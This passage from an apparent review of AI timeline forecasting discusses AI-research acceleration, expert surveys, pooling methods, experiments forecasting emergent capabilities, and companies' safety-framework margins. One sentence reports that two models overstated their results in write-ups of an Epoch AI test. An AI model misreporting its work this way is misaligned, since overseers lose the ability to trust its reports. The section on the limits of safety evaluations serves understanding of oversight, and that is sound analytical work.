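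Nostalgebraist's objection affects the research-taste forecast least, because that forecast assumes only that the recent pace continues, whatever caused it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if AI did not cause the acceleration, the same research effort must be yielding more progress than before, which is also a reason to expect faster progress later. He thinks the case for earlier automation of AI research is strong, because AI is closer to it than he had realised and is improving faster. He is less sure that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, because a shortage of computation for experiments could still slow it down.

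### Evidence from elsewhere

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He gave no measurement comparable to the October figures, so his remark is weaker evidence against them than new data would be. Even if the October report was right, Anthropic may have been further ahead in using AI for research.

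Naam considers that possibility when defending his own comparison. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times those in OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, and 114 times those in Google's data. Each gap is nearly seven doublings. He complains that Anthropic hasn't published data detailed enough for the same check.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, calculates that a 1.7-fold acceleration puts the world five months ahead of that scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to roughly 75% in July. These figures can all be right, because they measure different things. Research at one company could be speeding up on schedule while the jobs AI handles elsewhere are much shorter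 than the scenario predicted.

In the median simulation that survived filtering, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Epoch AI published in October, bears more directly on these simulations. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

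This counts against the simulations, though not decisively. A median researcher might also fail to match a successful new method on demand, and Anthropic's internal models may be better than the ones Epoch AI tested. AI can also speed up research by running experiments that people have thought of. An Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip ideas that would take a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them.

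Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these probably wouldn't change the main conclusion. If no Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the end of February 2027, about half of the simulations left after filtering will have been wrong.

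## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

The AI Futures Project publishes the threshold and the growth rate behind its dates, so a critic can reject one and keep the other. An expert who answers a survey usually gives only a date. Her date depends on how capable she thinks AI has to become and how fast she thinks it is improving, but readers can't see either assumption, and she may never have put numbers on them.

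Experts can forecast the same date while disagreeing about how far away the threshold is and how fast AI is approaching it, and their dates alone don't reveal this. Suppose two experts both say in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2040. The first thinks it is seven orders of magnitude of effective compute away and that AI gains half an order of magnitude a year. The second thinks it is fourteen away and that AI gains one order of magnitude a year. If they learn that the faster rate is correct, the first expert should move her date to 2033, while the second has no reason to move.

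Some forecasters show their reasoning. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) said that most futures in which AI fully automates AI research before 2028 seemed to involve a large breakthrough that broke the trend. This suggests that the author put the threshold beyond what steady progress would reach by then.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In autumn 2023 they contacted people who had published in six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part.

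"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a survey that asked AI researchers about full automation in two ways. One group estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and its combined forecast gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the 50% dates are 69 years apart.

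The gap also appeared in surveys before 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers put the full automation of labour 122 years away. Grace and colleagues found the gap again in 2022, with medians of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

The two groups came from the same population and had seen the same progress in AI, so they probably saw the trend similarly. If the trend is steady on a logarithmic scale, a threshold 93 years away is almost four times as far from current capability as one 24 years away. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" seems to have changed the level of capability people had in mind, which suggests that many had no settled view of the level required.

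Other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupation question had to first consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them notice more things that AI would have to do, but if so, they had not settled on a threshold beforehand.

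The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed numbers of years. For the task question, those who gave years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the unprocessed answers for occupations. The median respondent who gave years put a 10% chance 40 years away and a 50% chance 70 years away, but the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance within 50 years at 10%.

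Disagreement about the threshold can't explain this effect, because both halves were given the same definition. The form of a question can therefore double the forecast wait by itself, and some of the fourfold gap between tasks and occupations may also come from how the questions were asked. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight because they didn't know which was more accurate.

Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for full automation. Six of the seven gave only the earlier date, the one for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations.

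Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, which cut the expected wait by about a third. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. The dates for 32 narrower achievements, most of which people expected within ten years, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had only decided that AI was improving faster, the narrower dates should have moved more. So some people may have lowered their threshold for full automation, but the survey has no question that could confirm this.

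### Other people's inputs in Cotra's model

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions. Some questions matched inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' medians with Cotra's values.

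| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Computation per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 (her 2022 revision) | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

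The tournament had no question about the threshold, so Hadshar kept Cotra's prior. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model's median moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the probability that enough computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Their most aggressive inputs gave a median of about 2065, and their most conservative gave one after 2100. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* repeats the exercise with an Epoch AI model, whose median moved from 2036 to 2065.

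Expected spending made the largest difference. Cotra considered what companies would pay for a transformative model and worked backwards, while many of the tournament's forecasters took the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. On their assumptions, the largest training run would cost only about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $60 million, well above the superforecasters' figure for 2024.

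Cotra's spending trend depends partly on her view of the threshold, because companies will spend more if they think a transformative model is within reach. Someone who thinks such a model is far off will tend to expect slower growth in spending too, and both beliefs make the forecast date later. A calculation that treats errors in the distance to the threshold and errors in the growth rate as independent will therefore understate the uncertainty in the date.

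The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but their forecasts were for image recognition, where she expected faster progress than on a general system. They also forecast retail chip prices, and Hadshar notes that large companies pay two or three times less, which explains much of the difference in computation per dollar.

At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model gave about 35% when run with their inputs. Some of them may have rejected her threshold prior. The definition also explains some of the difference, because the tournament counted AI as transformative only if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a higher probability, 13%.

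These long-range answers weren't fully consistent. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070 but a 3% chance of the same economic growth by 2100, though the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. About 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, while 38% agreed that it would arrive by 2072.

### Dates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The 339 experts recruited include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

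The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

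These years leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. With that chance included, the experts' forecast reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5% (62.5% of 80% is 50%). The panel may also vote some time after AI crosses the threshold, because its members have to notice the crossing and agree on what the definition requires. The definition also varies, since a footnote to the same post describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance".

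The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, and a score of 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Dates on Metaculus, where anyone can submit forecasts, have moved much faster. The site's median for AGI was once 50 years away. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Late in 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030. Forecasters have given a date of October 2027 for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which sets a lower threshold.

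The expert panel's forecast and Metaculus's are about 20 years apart. They use different definitions, and the panel answered months before METR published its study of Anthropic. Metaculus forecasters also choose for themselves to forecast AI, and they read other forecasts. The Metaculus page lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the developments that might bring AGI sooner, so a move towards the project's dates would only weakly confirm its model.

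### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* evaluates forecasts on the 38 of 172 XPT questions that have known answers. Four of the outcomes concerned AI: scores on three benchmarks, and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. Across all four outcomes, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

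Both groups expected more carbon capture and cheaper green hydrogen than actually occurred, so neither underestimated technology in general. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, which supports using explicit extrapolation for that part of a forecast. Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relation to people's views on long-term risk, so it is no basis for choosing whose opinion of a distant threshold to trust.

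Comparing the expert panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon with later results tests the panel's view of the trend. On 20 April 2026 the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

The same experts gave a median of 2030 for a horizon of eight hours. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's long-run figure, but going from 3.4 hours to eight by 2030 implies a doubling time of well over two years. Medians from separate questions needn't be consistent, but few of the experts can have been extending METR's trend. If the 80% horizon is still about a quarter of the 50% horizon, AI had already passed eight hours by November 2026.

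In January, Cotra extended the trend to forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. The long-run doubling time implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised the figure to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. She gave a 60% chance to a result between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still be failing at 24-hour tasks half the time at the end of the year.

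Her range spanned only 1.4 doublings. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 spanned 3.6 doublings, which corresponds to a 60% interval of about 1.6 doublings on a bell curve. Measurement error alone could therefore have accounted for her whole range, leaving no room for uncertainty about the growth rate. The working week that METR reported in November was at the top of her range.

None of these results tests anyone's threshold. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. One XPT question will test a threshold in 2030, based on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

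### Combining two experts

A single forecast for a group has to combine its members' distributions, and the method can matter as much as what the members believe. Suppose Ana's distribution for the year AGI arrives is a bell curve centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 4 years, and Ben's is a bell curve centred on 2065 with a standard deviation of 12 years.

One method averages their dates at each percentile, which gives a median of 2050 and an 80% interval of 2040 to 2060. Another averages their probabilities for each year, as Grace and colleagues did after fitting a curve to each person's answers.

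| | Ana | Ben | Average of dates | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2030 | 2050 | 2040 | 2032 |
| Median | 2035 | 2065 | 2050 | 2042 |
| 90th percentile | 2040 | 2080 | 2060 | 2075 |
| Chance by 2036 | 60% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

Averaging the dates puts 80% of the probability between 2040 and 2060, even though Ana and Ben both think AGI probably won't arrive in that period. Ana gives it a probability of about 11%, and Ben gives it 32%. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps Ana's early dates and Ben's late ones, so their disagreement widens the interval.

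The last row matters most to someone preparing safeguards. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode, which nobody would board just because the experts disagreed. If Ana and Ben are equally credible, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 30%, but averaging their dates lowers the estimate to 4%.

When forecasts are pooled by averaging their probabilities, the variance of the pooled distribution is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. The second term measures how much of the spread comes from disagreement. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) uses this rule for a survey of inflation forecasts. For Ana and Ben, the individual variances are 16 and 144, which average 80. Their means are each 15 years from the midpoint between them, which adds 225. Disagreement therefore accounts for 225 of the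 total of 305, or 74%.

Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation on the questions in their first three surveys, and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. The panel's published percentiles for AGI, from 2039 to 2065, reflect the typical expert's own uncertainty, because the Institute takes the median answer for each percentile. A distribution pooling all the experts' forecasts would be roughly 40% wider if they disagree about AGI as much as they did on the earlier questions.

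Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey using the median of the researchers' probabilities instead of the average. After also combining the task and occupation questions, he got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Averaging the probabilities for occupations alone had given an 80% chance only by 2843. He found that the median always gave a more concentrated distribution than the average, but he had very low confidence that it was the better choice. For occupations in 2080 and 2100, many researchers' probabilities were close to zero and many others were close to one, so a single central curve represents few of them.

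Some evidence supports using the median forecast. On short-run yes-or-no questions, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports an error score of 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median and 0.1123 for their average, where lower is better. The gap was larger among the general public, at 0.1450 for the median and 0.1586 for the average. The median works well when people make independent errors around the same truth, because the largest errors have little effect on it. Experts with different thresholds in mind are estimating different things, so that reasoning doesn't apply to them. Scores on short-run events also don't show whether a distribution over decades is wide enough.

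### Judgement and explicit models

Human forecasters can allow for things that a model leaves out. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down, and Cotra's model forecasts only when enough computation will be affordable. Metaculus lists factors such as regulation, a loss of funding and a war over Taiwan, which a forecaster can weigh without writing equations for them.

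When a forecast based on judgement turns out wrong, it is hard to learn why. John Crox could trace much of the error in Cotra's date to her growth rates because she had published them. If the researcher survey's date of 2047 is wrong, nobody can tell whether the error came from the threshold, the trend or the wording of the question. The expert panel had collected 1.7 million words of written reasons by November 2025, but these rarely show how many years each reason added to or removed from a forecast.

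Forecasters can avoid some of this by estimating the parts separately, as FutureSearch did for *AI 2027*. A survey could ask when AI will reach a one-year time horizon and, separately, how likely the milestone would be at that point. If METR's next results differed from the trend the panel expected, anyone could replace the panel's answer to the first question with one based on the measured rate and keep the experts' opinions about the threshold.

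## Experiments in which the crossing can be observed

Forecasts of when AI will first automate its own research can be checked against at most one outcome. One outcome can't show whether a forecasting method is reliable, just as one rainy day can't show whether a 70% chance of rain was a good forecast.

Researchers can forecast when each of dozens of small neural networks will acquire a particular skill, then train the networks and compare the forecasts with when the skill appears. The threshold is the amount of training, or the network size, at which the skill appears.

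### Whether the jumps are real

Interest in such forecasts grew from a worry that models gain skills without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

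Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, and the answer has L tokens, then

chance that the whole answer is right ≈ p^L

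For a five-token answer, raising the chance of getting each token right from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the chance of a perfect answer from 3% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

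When this explanation is right, the threshold is easy to calculate. For 80% of five-token answers to be entirely correct, the accuracy on each token, p, must reach 95.6%, and a forecaster can extrapolate p to estimate when it will. But the calculation requires knowing how many steps must all succeed, and nobody knows that for a milestone such as automating AI research.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens can make a model look more accurate than it is, since writing 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong but misses the answer by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a fair measure for multiple-choice questions must reflect whether the model can tell right options from wrong ones. It reports that jumps still appeared under two smooth measures.

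Zhao, Qin and colleagues found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that a jump can be real even when the underlying change is gradual. They trained hundreds of networks to add numbers, varying only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. They then tested the networks on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that had the skill and a group that didn't, and the split remained when they were graded on a continuous score. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually. Someone who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump because a network that failed happened to be followed by one that succeeded.

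Part of the uncertainty about a threshold may therefore be irreducible. Even a forecaster who knew everything about a network's design could give only a probability that it would have the skill at a given size.

### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to locate a threshold using only models that were still below it. They placed models on a yardstick of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and described performance on a task as flat until the loss falls to a level E, then rising in a straight line:

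performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Training a model further on examples of the task, called fine-tuning, makes the skill appear in weaker models. More examples further shift E, the level at which the skill appears. Snell and colleagues fitted the curve E(D) = k(log D)^α + C to this shift, where D is the number of examples. They then extrapolated the curve to the few examples that a user might put in a prompt, to estimate the level at which the skill would appear without fine-tuning.

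The researchers fitted the curve on models with 3 billion parameters and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted level was close to the true one on all four tasks. On one task, the method worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times as much computation as those used for the forecast, but on another the limit was 1.9 times. If training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured, those factors amount to 14 and six months' notice.

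However, loss is an imperfect measure of capability. Berti and colleagues describe two versions of one model that predicted Basque, Arabic or Indonesian text almost equally well, but their scores on tests in those languages differed by up to seven percentage points.

A newer method makes the task easier instead of training the model on it. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave models varying amounts of help, such as part of a worked solution. With enough help, even small models that otherwise score close to zero get some answers right. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve in which extra help had much the same effect as extra computation. They fitted one curve to both help and computation, then set the help to zero to forecast how larger models would do alone.

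In the researchers' best example, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each token the smaller model wrote. Using models trained on at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the score of a 10²³ FLOP model on school mathematics problems to within three percentage points of its actual 25.9%. Ordinary extrapolation from the same models was 13 points too low. At 3.6-fold annual growth, this thousandfold increase in computation would take more than five years, although a company would probably change its training methods in that time. Because of random variation, the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when the researchers used one network for each amount of computation instead of averaging several.

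Besides these tests on existing models, Snell and colleagues forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion, so checking the forecast would require training a much larger version on the same data.

### A precursor inside the network

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) asked the narrower question of when during training a particular network will acquire a skill. He studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that has appeared earlier in a text. If the text contains A B C and later A B, a model with this skill predicts C.

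*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes the mechanism, which uses attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in a text to another. A head in the first layer, known as the previous-token head, attaches to each token a record of the token before it. A head in the second layer then copies the token whose record matches the current token. Because the second head depends on the previous-token head, the previous-token head is a natural precursor.

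*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) gives a simple equation that predicts roughly when induction will appear, based on how much text a network processes at a time. But the equation makes the same prediction for all networks with the same settings, so it can't explain why some of them learn the skill sooner than others.

Howe trained 30 small networks on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. They learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. He regularly measured how strongly first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and treated a score of 0.10 as a warning. The median warning came 975 steps before the network learned induction, and networks that reached 0.10 earlier almost always learned induction earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on training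 loss ranked the networks equally well but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, so in practice it detected the jump as it happened.

Howe used half of the networks to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and the skill appeared within that interval in all 15 of the others. Without the precursor, a forecaster would have needed an interval covering the whole range of 1,750 steps. Howe then publicly committed to the rule before training new networks under conditions he had not tried.

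| Networks tested | Rule | Blind test | Skill appeared within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of the original 30 | Fixed delay | No | 15 of 15 |
| Wider networks, less repetition in the text | Fixed delay | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| A new artificial language | Fixed delay | Yes | 9 of 10 |
| A new learning rate | Fixed ratio | Yes | 5 of 5 |

The rule changed before the last test because Howe had found changes to training that made the original one fail. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step, made the delay 2.27 times as long. Halving the amount of text per step had a similar effect. The ratio of the precursor's time to the skill's time was much steadier. Across 80 runs, in which the time needed to learn the skill varied threefold, the precursor appeared at a median of 84.3% of that time. The skill therefore appears at about 1.19 times the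 precursor's time, so if the precursor appears at step 5,000, the skill should appear at about step 5,950.

The last test was also the easiest to pass, because its interval was wide, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor's time. For a precursor at step 5,500, the window is 1,375 steps, more than four times as wide as the fixed-delay one. A rule that was right only 70% of the time would also get five out of five about one time in six. The advantage of the ratio is that a forecaster can use it after a change in settings, when there are no comparable runs to go by.

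If the precursor hasn't appeared by step 5,000, the rule also implies that the skill won't appear before about step 5,550. A forecaster who has only a prior over the threshold can't infer a minimum delay like this, because a year without a crossing rules out low thresholds but doesn't rule out a crossing next month.

### False alarms

Most of what happens before a skill appears doesn't help predict it. Research on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule, gives examples. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) found that an internal signal tended to come before grokking, but its timing barely predicted when grokking would happen. Memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, with a longer average lead than the signal. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics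 in Grokking* (2026) found a signal that can rise thousands of steps before grokking, but it also rose in networks that never learned the rule.

Howe therefore trained 33 "blocked" networks, which couldn't learn induction because he had either removed all repetition from the text or given the network only one layer. In his original language, the precursor never appeared in these networks. He then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without induction, and the precursor appeared in all ten blocked networks. To fix this, he changed the alarm to also require a slight improvement in the network's predictions of repeated text at the same time. This combined alarm never went off in a blocked network, and in the new language it gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice. Zero false alarms in 33 runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about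 9%.

Howe could design that trap because he knew what the precursor does. A signal that required no such knowledge worked less well. In earlier grokking experiments it seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test. It turned out to have been detecting mostly his own changes to the training.

The ratio of 1.19 may not apply to other skills either. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that the notice from another grokking signal grows as the 1.27th power of the time to grokking. If grokking takes twice as long, the notice is 2.4 times as long, whereas a constant ratio would double it.

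### Why somebody must have seen the skill before

Howe tested one skill, in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages, and doesn't claim that his method works for frontier models. He registered his predictions in his own public repository instead of with a third party. He also examined seven series of saved checkpoints from larger public models, and the precursor appeared before the skill in all of them. This supports the order of events, but the checkpoints are too far apart to test the timing. In one series, the precursor was present and the skill absent after 1 billion tokens of training, and the skill first appeared in the checkpoint at 21 billion.

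A company training a frontier model has one run, no blocked runs to compare it with, and no known precursor for most of the skills that worry it. Even if the ratio held, a skill that appeared on the last day of a 100-day training run would set off the alarm only about 16 days earlier.

The precursor gives a direct measurement of the remaining distance, so the forecaster needs no prior over the threshold once the alarm has gone off. The ends of Howe's final interval differ by a factor of only 1.23, compared with 14,400 for Lifland's range of required time horizons. But until the alarm goes off, the forecaster has no date for the crossing and still needs a prior. Howe could choose the alarm level and calculate the ratio only because he had watched many networks go on to acquire the skill.

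The other methods also depend on earlier successes. Snell and colleagues needed examples of the task, and van Adrichem and colleagues needed worked solutions. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) predicted how ten models would rank as coding agents before their developers had trained them to act as agents. They took successful attempts by stronger models, found the step at which the program first passed its tests, and checked, among other things, how likely each of the ten models was to take that step. The predicted rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 with the models' later scores, but they don't give a date. The method also requires a stronger model that has already solved the problems.

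For AI research, people can supply examples of successful attempts. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest giving an agent the first part of a successful attempt as a hint, though they haven't tried it. Forecasters might use this to predict how future models will score on research tasks, but they would still have to guess what score would let a company do without its researchers. The difficulty is greater for the danger thresholds in companies' safety policies, because the companies want to catch the first crossing.

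## Safety frameworks: testing below a danger level no one has located

A model may cause harm the first time it crosses a danger threshold, so AI companies rely on a safety margin. A company describes a dangerous capability, chooses tests that a model should pass some time before it has that capability, and strengthens its safeguards when a model passes them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted twelve developers that had published such a policy.

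The company can see which tests a model passes, but nobody can measure how far those tests are below the level at which the danger begins, because nobody knows what that level is.

### What three companies require

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every three months. It also called for a sixfold buffer between the warning level and the dangerous one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

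A year later Anthropic reviewed its record. In one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it admitted that its methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, and thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff wouldn't have to rush.

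The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. Anthropic now says it can't say in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It no longer promises to pause regardless of what its competitors do, because a lone pause could let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it clearly has the lead.

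OpenAI has used two capability levels since April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. High therefore serves as a warning level for Critical. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not described its capability tests in detail or said how it would respond to a Critical model.

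In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. The warning came in time to protect the public release, but it was late for development. A Critical model needs safeguards during that stage too, and OpenAI had already trained Astra far enough to test it.

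Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. If a model set off the warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or release, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. More precise tests can show that a model is further from the danger level than it seemed, but they don't increase the safety margin.

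By September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) was also applying some safeguards before models reached critical levels. In April 2026 it added a second set of levels to its framework, called Tracked Capability Levels, for some kinds of risk. A review of the updated framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but criticised the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

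### How large the margin has to be

The worst case for a company is a model that scores just below the alarm threshold. The company won't test again until the next scheduled date, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Once a model does cross the threshold, installing the safeguards takes more time. Somebody else may also find a better way to use the model, making it more capable than the tests indicated.

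Let W be the level that sets off the alarm and D the dangerous level, both in effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the company tests every Δ years, installing safeguards takes s years, and the tests understate the model by a factor of E, then the safeguards are ready in time only if

D/W ≥ E × g^(Δ + s)

If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI's data suggest, it grows about 3.3-fold (√10.7) between tests held six months apart. A safety margin of that size is enough only if the tests miss nothing and the safeguards are ready immediately.

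The other two terms are harder to estimate. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for AI agents with a basic setup and for agents with better tools and prompts, but a company can't know what improvements outsiders will find later. The table uses invented figures for both terms. It assumes that later improvements have the same effect as a threefold rise in effective compute and that safeguards take six months to install.

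| What the margin covers | 2.5-fold growth a year | 10.7-fold growth | 114-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth between six-monthly tests | 1.6 | 3.3 | 10.7 |
| The same, plus what the tests miss | 4.7 | 9.8 | 32 |
| The same, plus six months to install safeguards | 7.5 | 32 | 343 |

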